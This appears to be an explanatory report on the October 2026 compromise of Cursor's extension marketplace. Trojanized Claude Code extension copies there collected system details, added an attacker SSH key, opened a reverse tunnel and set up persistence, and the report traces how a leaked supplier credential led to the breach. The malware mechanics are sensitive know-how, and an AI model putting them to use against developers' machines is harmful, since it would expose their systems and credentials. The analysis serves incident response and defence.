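# How Cursor investigated and responded to the malicious Claude Code extension of October 2026

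## What happened in Cursor's extension marketplace on 29 October 2026?

Cursor is a program for writing code, with a built-in AI assistant. On 29 October 2026 an attacker placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension, an add-on made by Anthropic, in the online store from which Cursor installs extensions. For about 11 hours, anyone who installed or updated the extension from that store could receive a copy that tried to let the attacker log in to their computer remotely. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 people received one. Anthropic had no part in making the altered copies. Cursor removed them the same day and temporarily shut the whole store. Cursor's fullest account, *An update on our recent security incident* (the incident update), was published on 13 November and traced the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks AI.

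### Cursor and Claude Code

Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX on 14 August 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, confirmed the purchase and the price a day later. The attack came about eleven weeks after the merger, which is why Cursor's posts about its code editor also contain assurances about Grok Bot and other SpaceX products.

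Anysphere built Cursor from the open source code of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, which makes Cursor a fork of VS Code. A fork keeps most of the original's features, including its ability to run extensions, which are add-on programs that give an editor new functions. Extensions written for VS Code usually run in Cursor too.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. It competes with Cursor's own coding agent, but many developers want both. Someone whose employer already pays for Claude Code, or who prefers it for certain jobs, can install the extension and use Claude Code in a panel beside the code without leaving Cursor's editor.

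Anthropic writes the extension and puts its name on it, while Cursor delivers the file, a division of responsibility that few users would have had reason to think about. A developer who installed "Anthropic.claude-code" because they trusted Anthropic was also relying on Cursor's store to deliver the same file that Anthropic had released.

### How an extension gets from its publisher to a user

Microsoft runs a store for VS Code extensions but reserves it for its own products. Forks have to get their extensions elsewhere, and most use Open VSX, a public registry that the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit body for open-source software, maintains. CyberMaterial's *vs code forks expose open vsx risks* names Cursor, Windsurf and Trae among the editors that depend on it. For a Cursor user the file's path has four stages:

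1. The publisher, here Anthropic, packs the extension into a single file with a version number and releases it.
2. Open VSX lists the file and offers it to the public.
3. Cursor takes the file from Open VSX and keeps a copy on servers of its own. This stored copy is the marketplace cache.
4. The user's editor asks Cursor's extension marketplace for the extension and downloads the cached copy.

A cache is a common way to make downloads faster and keep them working when the original source is slow or offline. It also means the user never receives anything directly from Open VSX, let alone from Anthropic.

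The attacker acted at the third stage. Cursor reported in its incident update that the attacker had used a stolen credential to put the malicious copies "directly on the cache", and that Open VSX never held them. If that is right, a developer who checked the extension on Open VSX that morning would have found nothing wrong with it. Part of this account is supported by a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote on X that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected. The Register quoted the post, and the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises it. Anthropic had its own reasons to want that known, but its interests differ from Cursor's, and the two accounts agree. The specific finding that Open VSX was clean comes only from Cursor.

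An earlier problem with the same supply line shows why the stage matters. VS Code forks had inherited a list of recommended extensions from Microsoft, but many of those extensions were not on Open VSX. Anyone could claim a missing extension's name and upload anything under it, and the editors would recommend it. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* recounts how the security firm Koi demonstrated the risk by uploading a harmless placeholder under the name of a PostgreSQL database tool. Koi counted more than 500 installs. Cursor fixed its recommendations and the Eclipse Foundation tightened the registry. Those fixes addressed fake extensions that enter at the second stage, but they could not stop someone from swapping a genuine extension for an altered one at the third.

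### Three stores with similar names

The malicious copies appeared in the extension marketplace, Cursor's store for VS Code extensions. Cursor also runs a separate store, the Cursor Marketplace, for plugins that add abilities to its own AI agent. Cursor said in its incident update that the attack did not affect plugins from the Cursor Marketplace. Microsoft's separate store for VS Code had no role in the incident.

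Cursor did not always distinguish these stores in its own notices. In its first public post, the *Security notice* of 29 October, it described taking down "the VSCode Marketplace", which most developers would take to mean Microsoft's store, though Cursor meant its own. In *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese text of the revised notice, Cursor gave the web address of the plugin store and assured readers that "other extensions" from there were safe. To work out whether they were at risk, users needed to know which store their copy of Claude Code had come from. If they had installed it through Cursor's extensions panel in the usual way, it had come from the extension marketplace.

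### Automatic updates and what an extension may do

Many of the people who received a malicious copy may have done nothing that day to trigger the update. *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means* (Owen, 2026) notes that Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns the feature off. The editor checks the store for a higher version number, downloads the newer file and replaces the old one. Owen's piece is a secondary account based on press reports, but on this point it matches the standard behaviour of VS Code, from which Cursor inherits its extension system.

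The malicious copies were numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so an editor with an older release would have treated either one as the next routine update. Automatic updating, which normally helps security by getting fixes to users quickly, could therefore deliver the attack. Cursor accordingly addressed its warning to people who had "installed or updated" the extension.

Once installed, the extension could open any file the user could open, start other programs and send data over the internet, because VS Code and its forks run extensions as ordinary programs under the user's account. These editors have no barrier comparable to the one on a phone, which confines each app to its own space and asks the owner before the app may use the camera or contacts.

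Claude Code needs most of these powers for its legitimate work of editing files and running commands. Cybersecurity Help, writing about the Koi case, says a rogue extension could steal credentials, secrets and source code. A developer's credentials often give access to other systems too, such as an employer's cloud servers. The rule also limits the extension. If the user needs an administrator's approval to change some part of the system, so does the extension.

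### SSH keys, reverse tunnels and persistence

Cursor described the malicious code as an attempt to install a "persistent SSH backdoor", a hidden way into a computer. The backdoor needed several parts to work together.

SSH, short for Secure Shell, is the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Developers routinely use it to manage servers. Instead of a password, they usually use a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked strings of characters. The owner keeps the private key and puts the public key on the computer they want to reach, in a text file called authorized_keys. When someone tries to log in, the computer checks whether they hold a private key that matches an entry in the file. Anyone who can add a line to authorized_keys can therefore give another person access without learning or changing a password. The file normally belongs to the user,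 so an extension running as that user can write to it.

An attacker can use a new key to log in only if the computer is running the SSH service, the program that handles login attempts, and the attacker can reach the computer over the network. Windows and macOS leave the service off until someone with administrator rights turns it on. Home routers and office firewalls generally block connections from outside but allow most outgoing ones.

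A reverse SSH tunnel gets around the firewall by having the victim's computer connect to the attacker's server and keep the connection open. The attacker then sends login attempts back through it. The firewall handles this as an outgoing connection, much like the many that a developer's computer makes in a normal day.

The tunnel would close when the computer restarted or the network dropped, so attackers look for ways to make the malicious code start again, which is called persistence. On a Mac, they can use a LaunchAgent, a small file that tells the system to run a program whenever the user logs in. On Windows, they can use a scheduled task. Both are stored outside the extension's folder, so removing the extension leaves them in place, which is why Cursor warned that uninstalling might not be enough.

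Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, calls the incident a supply chain attack. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with something that the victims already receive from a supplier, and the supplier's normal deliveries carry the altered version to them.

### The exposure window and the order of events

Cursor said the exposure window ran from about 2:27 a.m. to about 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time on 29 October. Those times are 11 hours 8 minutes apart, but both are approximate, so the incident update's figure of "about 11 hours" is as precise as they allow. Press accounts such as Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) give the same times, but these came from Cursor and are not independent confirmation.

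California was still on summer time, seven hours behind UTC, so the window ran from 09:27 to 20:35 UTC. That covers nearly the whole working day in London. In Tokyo it ran from 18:27 to 05:35 the next morning, so a developer in Japan who searched only the records of 29 October could miss an infection from early on the 30th.

The window measures only how long people could download the malicious copies, and the code could keep running after it closed. A computer that downloaded the update at noon still had it at two o'clock, after Cursor had taken the copies out of the marketplace, and would keep it until someone cleaned the machine.

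The wider sequence begins more than three weeks earlier, at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) lists Cursor as a Fireworks customer and quotes a Fireworks spokesperson naming Cursor among those it was working with to manage the incident. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October. Their dates come from Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, and the date of the company's first bulletin comes from 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Several Fireworks customers reported incidents of their own that autumn, but David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. The early entries below therefore give the order of events but do not establish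 which Fireworks breach, if either, exposed Cursor's key.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers misuse of its internal credentials | Greig |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin | 杨 |
| 23 October | Attackers hit a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks machines | Greig |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks development machines through that provider | Greig |
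| 29 October, about 2:27 a.m. PT | Malicious copies become available in Cursor's extension marketplace | Cursor, security notice |
| 29 October, about 1:35 p.m. PT | The exposure window closes | Cursor, security notice |
| 29 October | Cursor publishes its security notice | Cursor, security notice |
| 30 October | Cursor starts to notify affected users and team admins | Cursor, incident update |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen | Cursor, incident update |
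| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated bulletin covering both breaches | Greig |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes the incident update | Cursor, incident update |

Cursor published its findings on 13 November, but much of the press reported them a day later, and some accounts wrongly date the attack itself to November. Cursor's first notice is dated 29 October, but its incident update dates that notice to 29 October in the opening line and 30 October further down. Cursor does not say in its account when the attacker obtained the key it had issued to Fireworks, or when its monitoring first detected the intrusion.

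## What did Cursor say and do in the first days?

### Who found the malicious copies

It is still unclear who noticed the attack first. Hall (2026), writing for Phorion, which makes security monitoring software for Macs, said in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the company had "discovered a compromise" of the extension on Cursor's marketplace. Heaton (2026) accepted this claim without question in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*. Cursor wrote only that it had removed the malicious version "immediately upon detection", which leaves open whether its own monitoring or someone outside the company detected it. Cursor's revised notice does not credit anyone outside the company.

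Dean Hardcastle is another candidate. OpenSourceMalware, a group that catalogues malicious packages, thanked him in *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) for alerting it "when he saw this happen in real time". Taken literally, this means Hardcastle saw it during the exposure window, but the group did not give the hour.

Cursor did not say what time it learned of the copies either, though its wording allows a guess. If it removed them as soon as it knew, and the removal closed the window, then Cursor found out shortly before 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time on 29 October, about eleven hours after the copies appeared. The researchers' published warnings came too late to have prompted the removal, though a private tip could have. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) went online at 09:26 UTC on 30 October, nearly 13 hours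 after the window closed, and OpenSourceMalware's post followed 16 minutes later.

*Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, as saying that the malicious version "was pulled very quickly". That may be a fair description of what Cursor did once it knew, but it is a generous one of the morning as a whole.

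### The takedown

Cursor first removed the malicious version and blocked further downloads of it. It then closed the entire extension marketplace as a precaution. This was reasonable because someone who can replace one extension may be able to replace others, and deleting the malicious file doesn't remove the access used to put it there. While the marketplace was closed, nobody could install anything from it.

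Cursor says it audited access to the marketplace and confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with any other extensions. It also replaced its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and reopened it.

Separately, Cursor worked with the cloud provider that hosted the attacker's server to take the server offline. Computers that already had the malicious copy would keep trying to connect even after the removal. The shutdown made those attempts fail, but it could not retrieve information that the code had already sent.

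The first version of the notice, dated 29 October, already lists all these steps. If that date is right, Cursor had finished them all, including the rebuild, less than ten and a half hours after the exposure window ended. The date is slightly uncertain, because Cursor later gave both 29 and 30 October for the same notice. Cursor's post on X about the incident is easier to date, because each X post's ID number encodes the time of posting. The ID in The Hacker News's link corresponds to about 12:46 a.m. Pacific Time on 30 October. Whichever date is right for the notice, the marketplace was back by late that morning, when Cursor revised the notice.

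Hall and Socket both reported that the malicious version was gone from the marketplace, and The Hacker News reported the brief shutdown. The only source for the audit, the new keys and the arrangement with the hosting provider is Cursor itself. The attacker kept trying after the keys were replaced. Cursor wrote in its incident update that it last saw and blocked attacker activity on 1 November, three days after the takedown.

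### Two versions of the security notice

In the first version of its notice, Cursor named only one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313. At 11:30 a.m. Pacific Time on 30 October, it added 2.1.312 and specified the Windows and macOS builds of both. The first version of the notice gave the time the exposure window closed, so Cursor must have published it after that, and readers had the incomplete warning for at most 22 hours.

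A note at the foot of the revised text attributes the change to updated indicators and a clarification of the affected versions. "Clarification" understates the change. On the first day, Cursor had written that it had "no evidence that other versions of the extension" were affected, and anyone running 2.1.312 could reasonably have stopped reading there. That sentence may have accurately reported what Cursor knew, but it was poor guidance. A few lines later, Cursor said it had audited access and found no other extensions altered. Either the audit had missed a second altered version of the same extension, or Cursor had found it and left it out.

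Cursor kept the "no evidence" sentence in the revision, where it refers to versions other than the two now named. Cursor removed its estimate that the attack had affected at most 5,000 users and did not mention the removal in the note at the foot. It added the assurance, already given on X, that Grok and other products were unaffected.

The changes to the file hashes had more practical effect. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. A security team can search thousands of computers for a known malicious file by looking for its hash, but this finds only exact copies. Changing even one byte produces a completely different hash, so the search will miss a copy that does the same harm but has a different version number.

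Cursor's first list had two hashes for the extension's package, the single file that the editor downloads. One was for Macs with Apple processors and the other was for Windows. The revised list has four hashes, including the original Windows hash but not the Mac one. Cursor first labelled that Windows package 2.1.313, then relabelled it 2.1.312.

| Malicious package, as labelled in the revised notice | Hash (SHA-256) begins | Hash in the first notice? | Version number in the first notice? |
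|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.312 for macOS | fcbb327e | No | No |
| 2.1.312 for Windows | 3de17229 | Yes, labelled 2.1.313 | No |
| 2.1.313 for macOS | 80402fdc | No | Yes |
| 2.1.313 for Windows | 6786ec90 | No | Yes |

A company that searched for the two hashes in the first notice could have found only one of these four packages, the Windows copy of 2.1.312, and none on its Macs. Searching by version number would have found both copies of 2.1.313. A company that did both searches would still have missed the macOS copy of 2.1.312. If it found the Windows copy, the match might have looked like an error in its own records, because Cursor had not yet said that 2.1.312 was malicious.

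The Mac hash in the first notice, which begins 432ccdee, matches nothing in the revised list, and Cursor did not explain where it came from. It could be a mistake, or it could belong to another altered file that Cursor later left out, in which case the revised list is incomplete too.

The first notice did contain better search terms than the version number. Cursor gave the network address of the attacker's server in both versions of the notice, along with the label "svc-telemetry", which the malicious code attached to the SSH key it added. Neither depends on the version of the extension, so a company that searched for them had a fair chance of finding every affected machine. But Cursor addressed its instructions to people who had installed 2.1.313, so a developer who saw 2.1.312 and moved on would never have run the check that could have caught the problem.

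In the revision, Cursor also added a hash for the malicious payload and extended its advice on where to look for the inserted code to both versions. It still named only Windows and macOS as affected, even though its revised list of traces includes file locations on Linux. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, Phorion and Ars Technica both reported that the malicious code had parts written for Linux. The attacker may have written one script for all three operating systems and placed it only in the Windows and macOS packages, but Cursor has not said so. Neither of Cursor's lists has a hash for a Linux package or for one built for Macs with Intel processors.

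The incomplete warning spread beyond Cursor's notice. Ars Technica and Phorion at first named only 2.1.313, and Phorion added 2.1.312 on 31 October. BleepingComputer also named only 2.1.313, which Bot Mutiny pointed out on 1 November after comparing BleepingComputer's report with the revised notice. Developers who learned of the attack from the early press and did not check Cursor's page again may never have heard that 2.1.312 was dangerous.

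### The dispute over where the file came from

While Cursor was correcting its list, researchers disagreed about whose systems the attacker had broken into, and therefore about who was in danger. If the attacker had taken over Anthropic's publishing account, copies of Claude Code in every store, including Microsoft's, were suspect. If the malicious file was on Open VSX, users of every editor that depends on it were at risk. If the attacker had got only into Cursor's store, only Cursor's users were at risk.

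OpenSourceMalware wrote on 30 October that the malicious version had gone out through the Open VSX registry, that its own sample came from there, and that an Anthropic employee owned the listing. It did not know whether an attacker had compromised that person or some other part of the publishing process. Later in the same post, the group conceded that the provenance of the files it had analysed was "not established", and that its findings did not by themselves demonstrate a breach of Anthropic's official release. The claim that the sample came from Open VSX is hard to reconcile with the admission that the files' provenance was not established.

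As a precaution, OpenSourceMalware also filed a threat report against version 2.1.313 in Microsoft's store. A security team relying on its database could therefore have flagged VS Code users who were in no danger and missed Cursor users who had 2.1.312.

Others pointed to Anthropic as the source. The chief technology officer of Phorion told Ars Technica that the malicious version had come from Anthropic's official account on the Cursor marketplace. An independent researcher whom Ars Technica also quoted published a post on 30 October titled "Anthropic hacked". *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports both details and notes that Phorion had first named Open VSX, then changed this to Cursor's marketplace the same day.

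The suspicion was understandable. The altered copies carried Anthropic's real extension ID, as Heaton noted, and appeared in the store under Anthropic's verified name. OpenSourceMalware found that only one file in the package, extension.js, differed from the genuine release. Cursor's marketplace takes its files from Open VSX, so a researcher who looked up the extension's publisher would also have found the Open VSX listing and the employee who owned it.

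Hall wrote that Cursor had pulled version 2.1.313 from its own marketplace, Microsoft's store and npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. Cursor doesn't run Microsoft's store or npm, so if the version did disappear from them, Anthropic or the services' operators probably withdrew it. Its disappearance from all three at once may have added to the confusion, because it would have made the release look bad everywhere.

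Anthropic denied being hacked and said the problem was in Cursor's marketplace. The researcher who had written "Anthropic hacked" later added that response to the post. Anthropic's response is consistent with the staff member's post on X about the official channels. Cursor had good reason to share the blame if it could, but it wrote in the first version of its notice that Anthropic had not developed the malicious copy.

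Microsoft, a company outside the dispute, published a supporting analysis on 30 October. According to Heaton, Microsoft confirmed that the bad versions never appeared on its own extension store or on npm. It owns both, npm through its subsidiary GitHub, so it could check them, but it also had an interest in clearing them. The finding does not clear Open VSX, but it makes a takeover of Anthropic's whole release process much less likely, since an attacker with that much control would probably have used the largest store.

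Socket, which sells tools for vetting open-source software, examined registry records and early claims about how the extension had spread. It reported in its headline that the malicious version was in Cursor's marketplace, sixteen minutes before OpenSourceMalware blamed Open VSX. Later on 30 October, The Hacker News, which had obtained a statement from OpenSourceMalware, reported that the problem had been traced to a compromise of Cursor's marketplace. Within about a day of the takedown, most published accounts identified Cursor's marketplace as the source.

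By then Anthropic had put version 2.1.314 on both Open VSX and Microsoft's store. The researcher quoted by Ars Technica said it came out several hours after the malicious copies appeared. It is not clear whether that was before or after Cursor removed them, or whether Anthropic released it in response to the attack or had already planned to.

### The missing explanation

In its first notice, Cursor wrote that a modified version of the extension "was made available" in its marketplace, but did not say who was responsible or how they did it. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its store, presumably because it thought someone had got into it. It did not say so, however, and the revised notice added nothing about how the attacker got in.

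Cursor and Anthropic had still not explained by 2 November how an altered copy could appear under Anthropic's verified name, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. The anoni.net community inferred that, with automatic updates on, the publishing account had been users' only safeguard against a malicious release. On 11 November, Heaton wrote that the attacker's access was still unexplained, though he thought the established facts were "enough to act on": the two versions, the two operating systems and the hours of exposure.

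Heaton is right about the immediate clean-up, since developers could look for a rogue SSH key without knowing how the attacker got in. That information mattered more to companies deciding whether to let their staff use the reopened marketplace, because without it they could not judge whether new keys and a rebuild had dealt with the cause. Its absence also left Anthropic under a suspicion that Cursor was in the best position to remove.

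Cursor may have had good reason to wait before describing the attacker's route. The attacker was active until 1 November, and describing the route while it was in use could have revealed what the investigators knew. That reason is weaker after the first few days, and Cursor has not publicly given it.

Cursor did not attribute the attack to a stolen credential until its incident update, 15 days after the attack and two days after Heaton's article. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) repeated this explanation. If Cursor is right, the attacker did not need Anthropic's account and could bypass the checkpoint that the anoni.net community had worried about.

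## What did the malicious extension do to a computer, and where did it fail?

Outsiders could analyze the malicious extension but could not inspect Cursor's store, so this is the easiest part of Cursor's account to check. Hall and OpenSourceMalware published analyses on 30 October, and Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) followed that evening, Pacific Time. The code sent details of the computer to the attacker, added the attacker's SSH key and set itself up to keep running. It usually failed to turn on the SSH service, which kept the attacker out of most machines, but not all.

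### How the code ran

OpenSourceMalware found 66 lines added above Anthropic's code in extension.js, the extension's main file. The editor runs that file from the top, so the added lines ran first each time it loaded the extension, which happens soon after the editor starts. The developer did not have to open the Claude Code panel or type anything. Hall found the same, and noted that the lines ran before the extension's normal start-up routine.

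Claude Code then worked as usual. The added code suppressed nearly all of its own errors, so a failed step neither stopped the extension nor showed a warning. Attackers often hide malicious code in installation scripts, but this package had none, so a security tool that checked only those scripts would have passed it.

### What the code collected

The published lists agree on what the code gathered:

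- the computer's name and the user's login name
- the operating system and processor type
- the paths of the user's home folder and the current working folder
- the email address in the user's settings for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code
- the computer's public IP address, which the code got from ordinary lookup services
- the names of certain environment variables

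An environment variable is a named setting that the operating system makes available to programs, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Cursor wrote that the code collected the variables' names. OpenSourceMalware wrote that it took up to 40 names, and only those containing KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASS, AWS (Amazon's cloud service) or GCP (Google's).

An attacker who sees the variable name AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY learns that the computer can probably reach an Amazon cloud account, but would need the variable's value to get in. OpenSourceMalware found that the values were "not placed directly in the initial beacon", meaning the report that the code sent to the attacker. The Hacker News credits the same finding to the security researcher Paul McCarty, but his sentence appears word for word in OpenSourceMalware's post, so it is not a second confirmation.

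The qualifiers "directly" and "initial" matter because an attacker who logged in later could have read the values. OpenSourceMalware found that the added code's only network activity was the IP address lookups, the report and the SSH tunnel. The code downloaded no further malware and ignored any response to the report from the attacker's server. On this evidence, no passwords or keys left the computer automatically, and an attacker could have taken them only if remote login worked.

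An attacker could still use the names, together with an email address and a folder path, to work out which victims worked for interesting companies and which cloud services those companies used. The code sent all this without encryption, so anyone able to watch the connection could have read it. It also tried to send the report to the victim's own computer, which would normally achieve nothing and may be left over from the attacker's testing.

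### The key, the tunnel and persistence

The code created the user's SSH settings folder if there wasn't one, then added the attacker's public key to authorized_keys. It also restricted who could open the folder and the file, probably because SSH normally rejects a key file that other users can change. None of this needed an administrator's approval.

The reverse tunnel needed a second key, a private one hidden in the extension, to log the victim's computer in to the attacker's server. According to OpenSourceMalware, the code then sent that server a request to reserve a port, a numbered entry point for connections, and forward anything that arrived there back through the tunnel. At the victim's end, the tunnel led only to port 22, the port a computer's SSH service normally uses. If the connection dropped, the code tried to reconnect after 60 seconds.

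To survive a restart, the code saved a separate script outside the extension's folder and used a different method on each system to start it:

- **macOS:** It added a LaunchAgent named com.apple.sysmond, which sounds like part of macOS but isn't, and set it to restart the script if it stopped.
- **Windows:** It tried to create a scheduled task that would run as SYSTEM, an account with almost unlimited rights over the computer. The task's name, SysMon, is also the name of a well-known Microsoft monitoring tool. If the code could not confirm that the task existed, it put a script in the user's Startup folder, which needs no special rights.
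- **Linux:** It added an entry to the user's crontab, a list of scheduled jobs, to run the script after each restart.

### Why remote login usually failed

The malicious extension failed to switch on the SSH service, but it still added the key, and Hall found that the tunnel could connect too. In both versions of its notice, Cursor said that errors in the code would make the SSH step fail outside "highly unusual circumstances", in which someone had started Cursor with administrator privileges. Cursor's description of that step included adding the key, switching on SSH and opening the tunnel, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. Cursor also contradicted it later in the same notice by saying that the extension still added the key.

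On a Mac, the code first checked whether Remote Login, Apple's name for the SSH service, was off. It would try to turn it on only if the reply contained the word "off". But macOS reports this setting only to programs with administrator rights, and without them the code got a message saying that it needed administrator access. Hall points out that this message does not contain "off", so the code acted as if SSH were already running and never tried to start it.

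Even without that mistake, the next step, switching on Remote Login, would have failed on most Macs. The code used sudo, a command for running other commands with administrator rights, in a mode that fails if a password is needed. Hall says this works only if the user already has passwordless sudo "cached or configured". Some developers set up their computers that way for convenience, and the faulty check may have been all that kept Remote Login off on their Macs.

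An extension does not get those rights just because the user has an administrator account. On macOS and Windows, programs normally run with ordinary rights until the user approves more. Cursor's claim that the extension lacked the necessary rights on most computers is therefore well supported. Its phrase "highly unusual" is harder to check, since Cursor gave no figures and some Windows developers do run their editor as an administrator when a project requires it.

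That habit may not have helped the attacker, because Hall found what looks like a separate error in the Windows routine. The code contained instructions to install and start an SSH server, but it passed them to a Unix program that a standard Windows computer doesn't have. If Hall is right, the installation would have failed even with full administrator rights, and Cursor's exception would apply only to Macs. Hall stated this more tentatively than the Mac finding, and Cursor never described the errors it meant.

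OpenSourceMalware described what the routines were meant to do and warned that they might fail without sufficient privileges. Hall made the detailed case that they contained programming errors. Cursor also mentioned errors in its first notice, and if the notice's date of 29 October is right, Cursor had found some before Hall published.

The attacker may have been receiving evidence of the Mac problem all morning, in the form of the same refusal message from one Mac after another. In the code excerpt that Hall published, the malicious code stored the reply to its Remote Login check with its other status notes, and Cursor says the report to the attacker included the backdoor's status. There is no sign that the attacker fixed the code in response. Cursor's revised notice listed a single hash for the malicious payload in both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, which suggests that the two versions had the same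 faults.

### Where an attacker could have logged in

Cursor concluded that on computers where the extension had no administrator rights, the attacker "could not have logged in through the tunnel". That is too broad because it overlooks computers where SSH was already running. On those, the attacker's key was in place and the tunnel led to a working login service, so the code did not need to turn anything on. Hall makes this point about Macs and adds that the same would be true if the user turned on Remote Login later. It should also hold for a Windows computer whose SSH server accepts keys from the user's own authorized_keys file.

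| Computer with the malicious extension | Could the code switch on SSH? | Could the attacker log in while the server was running? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac, SSH off, Cursor started normally | No | No |
| Mac, SSH off, Cursor started with administrator rights | Probably | Probably |
| Windows, SSH off, Cursor started normally | No | No |
| Windows, SSH off, Cursor started with administrator rights | Yes according to Cursor, probably not according to Hall | Depends on which of them is right |
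| Mac, SSH already on | No need | Yes |
| Windows, SSH already on | No need | Yes, if the SSH server accepts keys from the user's own file |

Most people never turn on SSH on a personal computer. Developers are more likely to, because they may want to reach an office machine from home or run tests on a spare Mac. Cursor did not estimate in its notices how many recipients had turned it on.

An attacker who logged in this way would have had the developer's own access, including to any credentials stored in the developer's files. The attacker could often have read environment variable values too, since many developers set them in files their own accounts can read.

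Cursor warned affected users that the limited data collection "does not rule out later credential access over the backdoor". This warning fits the evidence better than Cursor's statement that the attacker could not have logged in.

The attacker could use the tunnel only while the server at the other end was running. Cursor did not say exactly when the server went offline, but it was before Cursor revised its notice on 30 October, so the attacker had at most about 33 hours after the first copy became available.

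The shutdown left the attacker's key on the victims' computers. Without the tunnel, the key would have been of little use against a computer behind a home router or office firewall. But the attacker could still have used it to log in directly to a computer that accepts SSH connections from the internet, and the code had already reported the computer's public IP address.

None of this establishes that the attacker logged in to anyone's computer. Researchers cannot learn that from the extension's code and would need login records from the victims' machines or the attacker's server. Cursor's notices do not say whether anyone recovered the server's records.

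### Why the code had Linux routines

Claude Code's extension includes a compiled program that has to match the operating system and processor, so different kinds of computer need separate packages. The attacker wrote the added code in JavaScript, which can run on all of them. The code identified the operating system and then chose the matching routine. Writing this once and pasting it into each package would have been easier for the attacker than maintaining three versions.

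Cursor's revised notice gives a single payload hash for the Windows and macOS copies, which supports that explanation. If both copies contained the same code, the Linux routines were present but inactive on every infected Mac and Windows computer. This would also explain why Cursor's list of traces includes Linux file locations. Hall's statement that the backdoor worked "across macOS, Linux, and Windows" describes what the code could do and does not show that anyone received an altered Linux package.

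It is less clear why the attacker wrote Linux routines but did not alter the Linux packages. The attacker may have planned to alter them later and run out of time. Or Cursor may have missed an altered Linux package, although no evidence of one has emerged.

An altered Linux package could have done more damage than the Mac and Windows ones. Many developers use Cursor on a laptop to work on code stored on a Linux server, and the editor can then install the Linux version of an extension on that server. These servers usually already run SSH, which developers use to connect to them, so the attacker would not have needed to switch it on.

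## How did the attacker get into the marketplace?

According to Cursor's incident update, the attacker got into the marketplace by using each stolen credential to find the next. The attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI to access a store of old data, then used passwords in that data to get into some of Cursor's own tools. Another credential, taken from Cursor's internal data, let the attacker put files in the marketplace cache.

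Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders took some customers' secrets, and its spokesperson named Cursor among the customers it was helping. Nobody outside Cursor has published evidence for the later steps in Cursor's account. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, wrote that Cursor "has confirmed" the route, which suggests that someone else found it first. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) more accurately attributes the explanation to Cursor.

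### From a supplier's key to Cursor's tools

Cursor used Fireworks to train and run AI models. It shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket, which is a large folder on a cloud service. Cursor also issued an access key, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. Cursor wrote that Fireworks exposed this key and that the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

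The bucket was read-only, so someone with the key could copy its contents but not change or delete them. Restricting the key to Fireworks' own network might have prevented copying. Cursor says it has since tightened such restrictions for its suppliers, which suggests that this key worked from other networks.

The attacker found coding agent traces in the bucket, mostly from 2025. A trace is a stored record of what an AI coding agent read, wrote and ran in a session. The traces came from sessions with Privacy Mode off, and Cursor says it had permission to use them for training. Traces can easily include passwords and access keys. If an agent opens a settings file that contains an access key, or a developer pastes one into the chat, the key becomes part of the trace.

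Companies can run software that finds and redacts credentials in stored text. Cursor wrote that a small number of traces contained credentials "that had not been redacted", which suggests it had a process for removing them that missed some. Anything recorded in 2025 was at least nine months old by October 2026. Regular credential rotation would have made many of the credentials useless by then, but at least one still worked.

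Cursor wrote that, "starting with those credentials", the attacker reached some of the software services the company uses. These are programs that a company rents and runs over the internet, for jobs such as answering customers or storing code. Most of Cursor's traces presumably record customers at work, and a customer's passwords shouldn't open Cursor's accounts. Most likely, Cursor's employees use Cursor for their own work, and the bucket included some of their sessions. Cursor has not confirmed this, and its use of "starting" means the attacker may also have taken other steps that it did not describe.

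Cursor did not say which kind of credential the attacker used, so it isn't clear what should have stopped the attacker at this point. Many services require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when a person logs in. They usually can't require this of a program, so an access key meant for programs often works on its own.

### What the attacker took from those tools

Cursor lists the following:

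- some archived source code repositories that were not part of its live products, a few of them with business contact information
- limited customer support data and email conversations
- product usage figures and contact details
- summaries of some coding agent conversations
- some credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team

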